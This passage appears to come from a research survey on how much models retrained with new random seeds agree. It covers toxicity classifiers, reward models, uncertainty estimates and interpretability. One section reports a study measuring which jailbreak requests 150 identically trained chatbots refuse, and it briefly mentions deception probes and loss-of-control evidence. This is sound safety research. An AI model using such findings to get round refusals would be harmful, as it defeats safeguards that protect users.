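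| Test data | Accuracy of public ToxiGen model | Arbitrariness, ToxiGen runs | Pairwise disagreement, ToxiGen runs | Arbitrariness, Jigsaw runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 83.4% | 28.6% | 6.8% | 15.4% |
| DynaHate | 58.1% | 34.1% | 8.4% | 21.8% |
| Social Bias Frames | 64.1% | 34.4% | 8.7% | 24.4% |
| HateXplain | 67.8% | 31.9% | 8.4% | 26.6% |
| All four | | 34.2% | 8.3% | 23.9% |

The public Jigsaw model's accuracy ranged from 57% to 67%. Part of the difference in arbitrariness between the ToxiGen and Jigsaw runs must come from the unequal number of runs, 35 in one group and 16 in the other. But pairwise disagreement was also lower for the Jigsaw runs, at 6.9%.

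Gomez and colleagues compare the 34% of posts with conflicting labels to court cases that a judge decides by flipping a coin, and argue that such decisions violate freedom of expression and fair procedure. But they calculate that the runs typically split about 14% to 86% on these posts, or five runs against thirty, so a majority vote over many runs would give most of them a stable label. The legal objection still applies to a company that deploys a single run, because nobody can tell from one model which of its decisions another seed would have reversed.

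Labels that stay the same across training runs can still be wrong. The public ToxiGen model got 42% of DynaHate posts wrong, while two ToxiGen runs disagreed on only 8.4% of them. Jordan's image classifiers disagreed with each other about as often as they were wrong. The ToxiGen runs apparently share most of their mistakes, perhaps because they all start from the same pretrained model and learn from the same dataset. Some of these apparent mistakes may also reflect different ideas of toxicity in ToxiGen and DynaHate.

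Conflicts were more common for some kinds of content than others. Among the ToxiGen runs, about 35% of anti-LGBTQ posts received conflicting labels, compared with about 30% of posts attacking women or men. Among the Jigsaw runs, the rate for racist posts was more than twice that for posts attacking women or men. Gomez and colleagues suggest that implicit toxicity leads to more conflict, because rates were high on Social Bias Frames, where most of the toxicity is implicit. But ToxiGen is mostly implicit too, and it had the lowest rate even for the Jigsaw runs, which were not trained on it.

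To compare the runs with people, they used two more datasets with several human labels per post. They called a post unclear if at least one annotator disagreed with the others. The runs conflicted more often on unclear posts, although the training data did not show where annotators disagreed. But the runs also conflicted often on posts that every annotator had labelled the same way. A conflict between runs therefore indicates only a somewhat higher chance that people disagree about the post.

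### Images that split people but not models

Agreement between models is an even weaker sign of agreement between people. In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) fine-tuned eight image classifiers with three types of architecture and tested them on CIFAR-10H and FER+. CIFAR-10H adds about 51 human labels to each CIFAR-10 test image, and FER+ is a set of faces for which up to ten people each chose an emotion.

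| | CIFAR-10H | FER+ |
|---|---|---|
| People and models both unanimous | 33.1% | 22.8% |
| People split, models unanimous | 50.4% | 33.5% |
| People unanimous, models split | 2.6% | 5.2% |
| People and models both split | 13.9% | 38.5% |

When annotators disagreed about an image, the classifiers disagreed with one another only 22% of the time on CIFAR-10H and 54% on FER+. The classifiers differed in design, so we would expect them to disagree more often than models that differ only in random seed.

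The 50.4% figure is too high an estimate of how many CIFAR-10H images are ambiguous. If each of 51 people had a 1% chance of clicking the wrong button, 40% of perfectly clear images would show a split. Singh and Pakrashi also compared the degree of disagreement, which is less sensitive to stray clicks. The rank correlation between how evenly people split and how evenly the models split was 0.32 on CIFAR-10H and 0.42 on FER+, so model disagreement is related to human disagreement, but too weakly to identify contested images reliably.

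### Reward models that prefer one answer anyway

A single reward model can also score one answer well above another when people disagree about which is better. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied two datasets of human comparisons of chatbot answers, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Annotators had opposing preferences on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs where everyone's preference was slight.

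Zhang and colleagues trained reward models based on Llama 3 8B on these data. One model, trained to predict the majority's scores for HelpSteer2 answers on a five-point scale, scored its preferred answer an average of 1.57 points higher than the other when annotators agreed on a winner, and 0.86 points higher when most of them called the pair a tie. When some annotators strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other, the average gap was 1.34 points, closer to the gap for agreement than to the gap for ties.

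Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models give two responses closer scores when people disagree about which is better. They used AUROC, here the probability that one of these divisive pairs has a smaller score gap than a pair on which people agree. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than chance. Training on every annotator's label, instead of only the majority's, did not help. Chatbots used as judges had a similar problem. On MultiPref, the judge picked a winner about as often for divisive pairs (73.8%) as for pairs on which people agreed (73.1%).

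To find out why people split, Zhang and colleagues read samples of divisive pairs by hand. A pair could have several causes:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in writing | 14% | 22% |
| Two refusals worded differently | 20% | 0% |
| Refusing on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
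| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

They conclude that most disagreements between annotators reflect people's preferences rather than mistakes. Length and lists were also among the features that chatbots exaggerated when trained against ensembles of reward models. Five reward models can agree on a preference about length or lists that many users do not share.

### How majority labels hide a split

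Classifiers learn their confidence from the labels they receive. Suppose that a share $s$ of the labels on a group of similar posts are "toxic". If a classifier predicts the probability $p$ for all of them, its average training loss is

$$-s\log p - (1-s)\log(1-p),$$

which is lowest when $p = s$. If each reader has a 60% chance of calling such a post toxic, training on individual votes favours a prediction of 60%. With the majority vote of three readers as the label, 65% of the posts become "toxic". With 51 readers the share is about 93%, so collecting more votes and keeping only the majority makes the classifier more confident about the same divided readers.

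Comparing runs trained with different seeds would not reveal how annotators split, even if training preserved the split. If about 60% of annotators call a post toxic, three runs might predict 58%, 60% and 63%, but with a cut-off of 50% they would all label it "toxic". Runs give different labels mainly when the predicted probability is close to the cut-off. It can be close because annotators split evenly or because the classifier has learned too little about an easy post, which would explain why Gomez and colleagues found conflicts on both kinds of post.

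In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) measured how the way annotators' labels are used in training affects a classifier's confidence. In HateXplain, three people label each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagree on about half of the posts. The researchers trained one BERT classifier on majority labels, another on the shares of votes, and a third with a separate output layer for each of 106 annotators. On posts where annotators had split between hate speech and offensive, the classifiers' average confidence in their mistakes was 71% with majority labels, 65% with vote shares and 50% with separate output layers.

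All three classifiers were poor at predicting the majority label on posts that split annotators, with 55–58% accuracy compared with 80–83% on the others. Muhumuza and colleagues treat this as a failure that better training could not fix, but some of the error is unavoidable for any classifier. In the 60–40 example, another three readers would have a 35% chance of producing a "not toxic" majority. Even a classifier given the exact share of people who would vote each way could not predict which three readers the dataset had happened to use.

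### Limited data and varied labels

Researchers usually divide a classifier's uncertainty into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge, and more data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in the labels, and more data of the same kind does not remove it.

The standard way to estimate both, which *probly* (2026) uses in its benchmark with ten retrained models, relies on entropy. For a yes/no question, the entropy $H(p)$ is 1 bit when $p$ is 50% and falls to 0 as $p$ approaches 0% or 100%. If $p_m$ is the prediction of model $m$ and $\bar{p}$ is the average over $M$ models, then

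$$\underbrace{H(\bar{p})}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(p_m)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

*JUCAL* (2026) describes the two extreme cases. If all ten models predict 50%, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If five predict 99% and five predict 1%, the total is still 1 bit, but only 0.08 bits are aleatoric and 0.92 are epistemic.

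A contested post can produce the first pattern if the training data include the split votes. If the data contain only majority labels, all ten models may predict 99%, and the formula then gives almost no uncertainty of either kind. As *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (2024) points out, a classifier can learn at most the variation in its labels, and many datasets record only one label per item.

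Ali, Lahoti and Gummadi (2021) connect predictive multiplicity with epistemic uncertainty in *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination*. They argue that if equally accurate classifiers agree on an item and are still wrong, the label must be noisy. This assumes that the classifiers are flexible enough and cover the plausible alternatives. Runs that differ only in their fine-tuning seed probably don't cover those alternatives. On DynaHate, this reasoning would lead us to blame bad labels for most of the 42% error rate, but shared gaps in the training data could explain it just as well.

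Experiments suggest that current methods do not cleanly separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) found strong correlations between the two estimates. Some correlation is inevitable, since the true label variation on ImageNet photographs had a rank correlation of up to 0.45 with the epistemic estimates. But the entropy formula adds to the correlation by calculating both estimates from the same predictions. In *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), ensembles trained from scratch did best, but their aleatoric estimates still responded to changes that should have affected only epistemic uncertainty.

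*Uncertainty separation via ensemble quantile regression* (2024) proposes a more direct test, which is to collect more data where models are uncertain and train again. The part of the uncertainty that goes away was epistemic. The rest could come from careless labelling or from a contested concept, because more labels from the same kind of annotators under the same instructions would not remove either.

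### Learning from the spread of votes

Some newer reward models are trained to predict how much people disagree. Zhang and colleagues trained one on all the annotators' votes, including whether each preference was slight or strong, to predict an average score and a variance for each answer. Its AUROC for recognising divisive pairs was 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and it predicted preferences about as accurately as ordinary reward models. A model that predicted the whole distribution of HelpSteer2 scores reached 0.65. These models are better than chance, but they would miss many divisive pairs.

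Comparisons alone cannot determine both the average and the variance. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, write the probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 as

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right),$$

where $r$ is an answer's average score, $s$ is its standard deviation, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the probability is 76%. Doubling all the scores and standard deviations leaves it at 76%, so no number of comparisons can tell the two versions apart. This is underdetermination, and it makes the variances hard to interpret even if the votes are perfectly recorded.

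Fang and colleagues add two thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, which sort answers roughly into bad, normal and good. If 84% of judgments place an answer above $\tau_1 = 0$ and 50% place it above $\tau_2 = 1$, the average and standard deviation must both be 1. For a small model of this kind trained on MultiPref, adding such labels raised accuracy from 73.2% to 80.4% on one benchmark and from 57.7% to 58.2% on another. An ordinary reward model, which predicts no variance, did slightly better on the second benchmark, at 59.3%. The labels came from a much stronger language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so some of the gain may reflect that model's judgment, and the learned spread does not purely measure disagreement among people.

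An ensemble can also represent the split among annotators directly. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) looks for a small set of reward models whose votes split in the same proportions as the annotators' votes, so that if 60% of people prefer an answer, about 60% of the reward models do too. Disagreement within such an ensemble reflects disagreement among people because the ensemble is trained to match their votes, whereas models that differ only in their seed are not trained to disagree in this way.

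### Why annotators disagree

Annotators can disagree even when a concept is well-posed, because an annotator may be careless, lack context, or be following vague guidelines. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a user asked a chatbot to pretend to be a database server. One answer described what such a server does, and the other started acting like one. Asking the user what they wanted would settle which answer is better.

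One test for carelessness is to ask the same people again. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 people label 50 items in each of four language tasks, then label them again two weeks later. Earlier annotators had disagreed on these items. People gave the same answer only 74% of the time. When judging whether a text was offensive, they disagreed with themselves on 26% of items and with one another on 32%. If everyone had been equally inclined to call each text offensive, those two rates would be the same. On these difficult items, stable differences between people therefore seem to explain only about a fifth of the disagreement.

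Abercrombie and colleagues proposed that an item is subjective if people are consistent over time but differ from one another, and ambiguous or difficult if they are also inconsistent over time. The experiment did not support this. Two experts classified the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, and their classifications were not significantly related to the measured consistency. The experts also agreed poorly with each other, so the problem may be their classifications as much as the proposal.

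Muhumuza and colleagues tested for careless reading in another way, using the words that HateXplain annotators highlighted to justify their labels. When one annotator chose "hate speech" and another chose "offensive", their highlights overlapped about as much (0.59 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1) as those of pairs who chose the same label (0.57). This suggests that the annotators who disagreed noticed the same evidence but had different thresholds for hate speech. It does not show whether their values differ or whether each annotator would apply the same threshold again.

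Clearer instructions can greatly reduce disagreement. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) reports an experiment in which three groups annotated the same 200 Twitter posts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.20 among people who followed their own views, 0.15 among those given a short definition of hate speech, and 0.78 among those given detailed guidelines. The short definition evidently left most of the difficult choices open, while the detailed guidelines settled them. High agreement shows that people applied the same rules, but it doesn't show whether those rules were right.

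The best remedy for annotator disagreement depends on its cause. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) modelled the rules that individual annotators seemed to follow when labelling chatbot conversations as safe or unsafe. Some had misunderstood what they were supposed to judge, which calls for clearer instructions. Others labelled a response unsafe because it deflected a harmful request instead of refusing it. The policy did not specify whether deflection was enough, so the policy's writers had to decide.

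When people's values differ, the choice of annotators affects the labels. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) cites a study in which African American and LGBTQ annotators rated comments as more toxic than a control group did. But people's moral values and individual labelling habits predict their safety labels better than demographics do, according to research reviewed in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026).

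### Whether the labels measure the concept

Social scientists have long had to measure things that people define differently, such as democracy or intelligence. They call the property they want to measure a construct, and a measurement that captures it has construct validity. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach brought this approach to research on fairness in computing. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) explains that their framework treats validity and reliability as separate requirements. A bathroom scale that always shows two kilograms too much is reliable but not valid. Similarly, agreement between models trained with different seeds is evidence that their outputs are reliable, but not that they are valid.

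The framework also separates the background concept, with all its competing meanings, from the systematised concept, the precise definition that researchers adopt before choosing a procedure for producing scores. For a toxicity classifier, "toxic" is the background concept, detailed guidelines are the systematised one, and the labels and the trained classifier are the procedure. An annotator who misreads the guidelines introduces an error into the procedure. If two annotators disagree because the guidelines do not cover reclaimed slurs, the developer has not finished defining the concept, so the classifier's scores for comments containing those slurs cannot yet be judged wrong.

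*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review in which more than half of the AI benchmarks used a contested definition of what they measured, or none at all. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that "safety" is not a single concept, because many harms exist only in relation to competing values and interests.

Validity also requires distinguishing a concept from similar ones. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) gives a study of strategic deception the top rating for validity only if, among other things, the study distinguishes deception from sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. A classifier trained on labels that mark both the same way could not make that distinction.

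## Refusals in 150 language models from repeated pretraining

Two chatbots can learn from the same text, go through the same safety training and still refuse different harmful requests. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this difference comes from repeating pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Gomez and colleagues had repeated only the last stage.

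### Three pretraining runs for each data recipe

The pretrained models come from DataDecide, a public collection built for comparing pretraining data. A data recipe is a body of text and the choices about how to filter and mix it. For each of 25 recipes, DataDecide includes three models with 1 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens. The three differ only in a seed that sets both the starting weights and the order of the data. Chang and colleagues gave each of the 75 models the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models.

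Each model responded 20 times to each of 3,212 harmful requests. The requests came from public benchmarks, and all used wording meant to make a refusal less likely. The researchers had removed prompts that overlapped with the safety-training data. A model's refusal rate on a prompt is the share of its 20 responses that WildGuard, an automatic judge, classified as refusals. The correlation between two models' refusal rates across prompts measures how far they tend to refuse the same ones.

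### Correcting for sampling noise

Twenty responses give only a rough estimate of the refusal rate. If a model refuses a request half the time, the measured rate has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/20} = 0.11$, or 11 percentage points. Even two identical models would have somewhat different measured rates, so the correlation between those rates would be below 1.

Chang and colleagues used a correction that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904. Each measured rate is the true rate plus a random error. The errors of two models are independent, so they leave the covariance between the models unchanged on average, but they increase the variance of each model's rates. A model's reliability, $\rho$, is the share of that variance that comes from real differences between prompts. The errors shrink the correlation by a factor of $\sqrt{\rho_a \rho_b}$, and dividing by this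 factor restores it:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{measured}}}{\sqrt{\rho_a \rho_b}}.$$

Suppose two models have reliabilities of 0.90 and 0.80. The product is 0.72, and its square root is about 0.85, so a perfect match between their true rates would appear as a correlation of about 0.85. Correcting a measured correlation of 0.68 therefore gives 0.68/0.85 = 0.80.

To estimate the reliability of a model's refusal rates, the researchers calculated one set of rates from its odd-numbered responses and another from its even-numbered ones. The correlation $h$ between the two sets understates the reliability of rates based on all 20 responses, because each set uses only ten. The Spearman–Brown formula, $\rho = 2h/(1+h)$, adjusts for this. If $h$ is 0.90, the reliability is about 0.95.

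In a first batch of twelve models, reliabilities ranged from 0.935 to 0.953. For models from the same pretraining run, the correction raised the average correlation from 0.930 to 0.984. Chang and colleagues also repeated the safety training of these twelve models with the same seeds, changing only how the GPUs divided the work. The old and new versions had a measured correlation of 0.945 and a corrected one of 0.9999, so they differed no more than two sets of answers from a single model would.

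### Which requests a model refuses

| What differs between the two models | Average corrected correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-training seed only | 0.984 | 0.982–0.985 |
| Pretraining seed | 0.811 | 0.804–0.817 |
| Pretraining seed and data recipe | 0.779 | 0.766–0.788 |

A new pretraining seed lowered the correlation far more than the further change to a new data recipe did. The order was the same for all 25 recipes. It also held when the researchers replaced the safety examples for one recipe, which changed the difference between the first two kinds of pair only from 0.175 to 0.178.

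If each model's pattern of refusals is a sum of independent parts, the correlation between two models is the share of the variance that comes from parts they have in common. By this rough estimate from these correlations, about 78% of the variance would be common to all 150 models, which share an architecture and a safety-training method. The data recipe would account for another 3%, the pretraining run for 17% and the safety-training seed for 2%. Most of the difference between models' refusal patterns would therefore come from the pretraining run.

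That part of the pattern is stable enough to identify the run. For each of the 75 pretraining runs, Chang and colleagues took one of its two models and looked for the most similar pattern among the remaining models, one from each run. The closest match came from the same run every time, and 98% of the time when they used only 50 randomly chosen prompts. They were less reliable at identifying the data recipe of a model from an unfamiliar pretraining run, getting only 24 of 50 right (48%, compared with 4% expected by chance).

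A pattern of refusals can thus be a stable property of one pretraining run and still reveal little about the data or recipe. A developer who repeated only the safety training would see nearly the same pattern each time and could easily attribute it to the training data.

The correction has removed the sampling noise, so the disagreement between pretraining runs is a lasting difference. It looks like underdetermination, since the goal of refusing harmful requests is fairly clear for most of these prompts, but the training data don't determine how a model will respond to unfamiliar wording. As with the T5 reward models, models that share a pretraining run respond to such wording in similar ways.

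### Running the same seed again

Chang and colleagues tested whether the seed itself determines the pattern by pretraining one of the 75 models twice more with its original seed. The reruns began with the same weights and read the data in the same order. After safety training, models from these three runs had an average correlation of 0.844 with one another. For the same recipe, the average was 0.814 for models with different pretraining seeds and 0.985 for models from a single pretraining run. Reusing the seed therefore closed only about 18% of the gap between those two averages. On harmless prompts, reusing the seed did not raise the correlation, which was 0.819 compared with 0.851 for different seeds.

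Reusing a seed fixes a run's starting point but does not control GPU rounding errors, which training amplifies. In short test runs from identical weights, nearly every block of weights differed between runs after the first training step, by a few millionths of its size. After 100 steps the difference was about 2%. The first full rerun ended, after 69,369 steps, with weights 94.4% as far from the original run's as those of a run with a different seed.

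Summers and Dinneen's image classifiers were similarly sensitive to tiny changes, but Dufour and colleagues' same-seed image generators stayed much closer together. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, rounding differences during safety training also had no detectable effect on refusals.

The researchers also trained two models that each combined the starting weights of one run with the data order of another. The correlation was 0.822 for pairs of models that shared only the starting weights, 0.822 for pairs that shared only the data order, and 0.823 for pairs that shared neither. Models from one pretraining run apparently refuse the same prompts because they start from the same finished network. Another laboratory could not reproduce that network's refusals from the published seed and data alone.

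### How often a model refuses

The data recipe matters much more for a model's overall refusal rate. Correlation doesn't measure differences in that overall rate. If model A refuses three prompts 90%, 60% and 30% of the time, and model B refuses them 80%, 50% and 20% of the time, their correlation is 1, although A's refusal rate is ten percentage points higher. A third model with rates of 30%, 60% and 90% has the same average as A but a correlation of −1 with it.

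Chang and colleagues divided the variance in overall refusal rates between the three sources:

| Source | Share of variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49% | 12–70% |
| Pretraining run | 32% | 16–59% |
| Safety-training seed | 19% | 11–37% |

The intervals are wide, so the ranking of the three sources is uncertain. But the shares for the two kinds of seed are large enough to make comparisons of recipes using one model each unreliable. Such comparisons put two recipes in the opposite order from their six-model averages 23.4% of the time. A single model's overall rate estimated its recipe's rate with a standard error of 3.44 points, about the same as the 3.5-point standard deviation between recipes. Using three pretraining runs would reduce the error to $3.44/\sqrt{3} = 1.99$ points.

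### Errors by the automatic judge

WildGuard often misclassified refusals as compliance. Its labels gave a refusal rate of 47%, but Chang and colleagues estimated about 72% after checking a sample by hand. An error that affected all prompts equally would not change the correlations. It would be more serious if two models from the same pretraining run wrote such similar responses that WildGuard mislabeled both in the same way, because that would exaggerate their agreement.

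To test this, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models without knowing which model had written each one. With these labels, the average correlation was 0.635 between models from the same pretraining run and 0.479 between models from different runs, before correction for noise. The difference was 0.156 (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294), compared with 0.203 using WildGuard's labels for the same responses. The effect therefore does not depend on WildGuard's labels, at least for these four models, but those labels may inflate its size considerably.

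### Linguistic information and two outlier runs

Repeated pretraining reproduces some other properties much more consistently. *PolyPythias* trained probes to read seven kinds of linguistic information from its models' activations, including parts of speech, names and sentiment. The probes did about equally well across seeds, and their scores rose at similar stages of training. Because each model had its own probes, this shows that the models encode similar information but leaves open whether they encode it along the same directions.

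The models' answers also differed more than one might expect from their probe scores. On multiple-choice questions, agreement between seeds was about 0.7 early in training and later settled at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers suspect that agreement was higher early on because the models were all giving the same wrong answers.

Two of the 50 runs, both among the ten with 410 million parameters, had sudden spikes in training loss and unusually low final accuracy. The researchers used statistics of the weights to sort each run's checkpoints into five stages. The other runs passed through the stages in order, while these two skipped a stage and later returned to an earlier one. They departed from the usual order long before their accuracy dropped. However, predicting final accuracy reliably required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps,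 which was too late to save much computing time.

### Neurons and attention heads

Most individual neurons have no close counterpart in a network trained from another seed. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five versions of GPT-2 that differed in their random starting weights. For each neuron in one network, they found the neuron in each other network whose activity correlated most strongly with it over 100 million tokens. Their baseline was the best correlation after randomly mixing the other network's neurons. Only 1.23% of neurons in GPT-2 medium beat this baseline by more than 0.5, compared with 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia 160M.

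The cut-off of 0.5 is arbitrary, but the neurons that passed it were usually easy to interpret. One was active when the previous token contained a comma. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) later found that such neurons appear early in training and that more than 80% remain universal at later checkpoints. Although few neurons are universal, removing them made the networks' predictions significantly worse.

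Attention heads recur more often across training runs. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-style models up to 50 times per design and matched heads by which tokens they attend to. In a model with eight layers, the average similarity of the best matches was about 1.0 in layer 1 but 0.70 in layer 5. Training with weight decay, which keeps weights small, made the heads considerably more stable.

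The same kind of attention head can also appear in different layers in different runs. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports that versions of Pythia 14M learned to distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words at a similar pace, but that the layer containing the key attention heads varied with the seed. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025), heads that attend to the previous token emerged at roughly the same point in training in every seed of Pythia 14M. A finding about what a head does and when it develops may therefore hold in another run even if the head is in a different layer.

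### Features in rotated coordinates

Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features have a further problem, because separately trained networks can represent the same information along different directions. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) trained an SAE on one version of Pythia 70M and applied it to eight others. In most layers, it reconstructed their activations worse than a constant average would. McCann then calculated one rotation for each pair of networks from a single batch of activations. After this rotation, the same SAE explained 85–99% of the variance.

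That recovery is weaker evidence of shared features than it appears. On a much smaller model, McCann's SAEs explained 94–98% of the variance in random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. Good reconstruction may therefore require little more than matching that mean and covariance. A stricter test is whether the features fire on the same tokens. Their average correlation across networks rose from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.44 after the rotation, so they matched only partly.

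McCann also trained a separate SAE on each network and found that most feature directions had close matches without rotation, with an average similarity above 0.9 in the middle layers. This is surprising if the networks' coordinates differ by a random rotation, because unrelated directions would almost never match so closely. One possible explanation is that the SAEs shared their starting weights, as the Gemma Scope SAEs did.

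Steering vectors, directions that researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour, did not transfer directly either. McCann built vectors in one network for sentiment, names and the size of numbers. Adding them unchanged to the other networks disturbed predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as adding them to the original.

Chang and colleagues found a similar mismatch for refusal. In twelve of their models, they took the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless instructions. The resulting directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.947 between models from the same pretraining run and −0.021 between models from different runs. Two runs could have dissimilar directions and still handle refusal the same way if one network were a rotated version of the other. But the two networks would then give the same answers, so rotation could not explain why the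 runs refuse different prompts.

### Larger models

The pretraining seed may matter less in larger models. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token predictions of Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. After diverging early in training, the larger models slowly became more alike across seeds, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had begun. Even in the larger models, predictions varied more across seeds for rare tokens than for common ones.

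Chang and colleagues' results show no clear trend of this kind. For one data recipe, changing the pretraining seed as well as the safety-training seed lowered the correlation by 0.204 in models with 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. All the models came from the DataDecide family and received similar safety training, so the size of the effect could differ in other families. Testing much larger models would be expensive. In a study Chang and colleagues cite, pretraining each of ten 7-billion-parameter models took about 15,000 GPU-hours.

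## What the cases share, and how to read a new one

In all eight cases, it took more than a comparison of seeds to work out what agreement or disagreement between runs meant.

| Case | Trained again | Compared | Did the runs agree? | Further test | Reading it supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan's image classifiers | Whole network | Accuracy, and labels of single images | Nearly equal accuracy, different labels for 5% of images | Scoring each run on two halves of the test set | Differences in accuracy are mostly noise |
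| Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models | Pretraining, fine-tuning or both | Accuracy, and choice of the best new answer | Yes on accuracy, less than half the time on choices | Comparing runs with and without shared pretraining | Underdetermination |
| Paulo and Belrose's sparse autoencoders (SAEs) | SAE on a fixed network | Feature directions | On 42% of features | Changing dictionary size, sparsity and training length | Partly unfinished training, partly underdetermination |
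| Gerasimov and colleagues' 96 SAEs | SAE on a fixed network | How often each feature returns | Almost always for 52% of features, almost never for 10% | Comparing subspaces, and using a random network as a control | Some unstable features share a reproducible subspace |
| Farquhar and colleagues' unsupervised truth probes | Probe on a fixed network | Property that the probe predicts | Only in some settings | Adding known distractions to the prompt | Underdetermination, even where seeds agree |
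| Natarajan and colleagues' deception probes | Probe on a fixed network | Lies that the probe detects | Yes, because the objective has one best solution | Changing the prompts that define deception | Still open between several concepts and narrow training data |
| Gomez and colleagues' toxicity classifiers | Last stage of training | Labels of single posts | Not on 34% of posts | Comparing the runs with several people's labels | Conflict between runs is a poor guide to contested posts |
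| Chang and colleagues' chatbots | Pretraining, safety training or both | Which requests a model refuses | Closely with shared pretraining, less without it | Correcting for sampling noise | A lasting difference between pretraining runs |

Agreement was no easier to interpret than disagreement. Farquhar and colleagues' probes agreed when they had all learned Alice's opinion instead of the truth. Philosophers of science have long debated when agreement supports a result, and their work helps explain why repeating training with new seeds settles so little.

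### Agreement among different methods

Philosophers call a result robust if scientists reach it in several different ways. The population biologist Richard Levins gave an influential defence of relying on such results in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). He pointed out that every usable model of a population contains false simplifications, so a result might come from the simplifications instead of the biology. He proposed studying the same problem with several models that simplify in different ways but share a biological assumption. If the models agree, the result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification.

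Levins also described a case where agreement misleads. Two models both implied that species with a higher growth rate have smaller populations on average. But both also assumed that a high growth rate makes an overcrowded population shrink faster, which may not be true. The simpler model is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{rx(K - x)}{K},$$

where $x$ is the population, $r$ its growth rate and $K$ the number of animals that the environment can support. Levins noted that adding predators, with a term $-px$, can reverse the conclusion. The population then settles at $K(1 - p/r)$, which increases with $r$. If $K$ is 1,000 and $p$ is 0.1, raising $r$ from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the population from 500 to 750.

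The philosopher William Wimsatt used a calculation to explain the value of agreement between methods. If $n$ methods fail independently, each with probability $p$, the probability that they all fail is $p^n$. Three methods that each fail 20% of the time would all fail only 0.8% of the time. Wimsatt also warned that robustness is illusory when the methods only seem independent (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, 2023, *Robustness analysis*). Ten training runs on the same flawed data can all make the same mistake, so multiplying their error rates would greatly exaggerate how reliable their agreement is.

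Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, argues that a new experiment is useful if it eliminates an explanation that earlier ones left open, and that it need not be independent of them. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jittering in water. He saw the same motion with pollen from other plants, which ruled out the unusual shape of the first grains as the cause, and then with powdered minerals, which ruled out a life force. Brown's experiments were useful even though they shared most of their conditions and could have failed for the same reason. The physicist Jean Perrin later cited such experiments as evidence that invisible movements within the liquid push the particles around.

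On Schupbach's account, a new method adds support if the favoured hypothesis predicts that the result will recur and a remaining rival predicts that it won't. It adds more support if the rival was plausible and fitted the earlier evidence well.

A new seed changes only the random choices in training, so it can only show that a result doesn't depend on those choices. A result caused by a quirk of the data, labels, architecture or objective should reappear under a new seed as reliably as a real feature would.

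### Objections to robustness arguments

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober criticised Levins's method in 1993. Bycroft reports in *Going Outside the Model* (2010) that they concluded the idea of robustness "lacks proper definition". They also objected that models can agree because of something they have in common rather than something about the world. If scientists know that one of the models is true, anything all the models imply must be true. But the models' agreement proves nothing if they are all false, or if nobody knows whether any is true.

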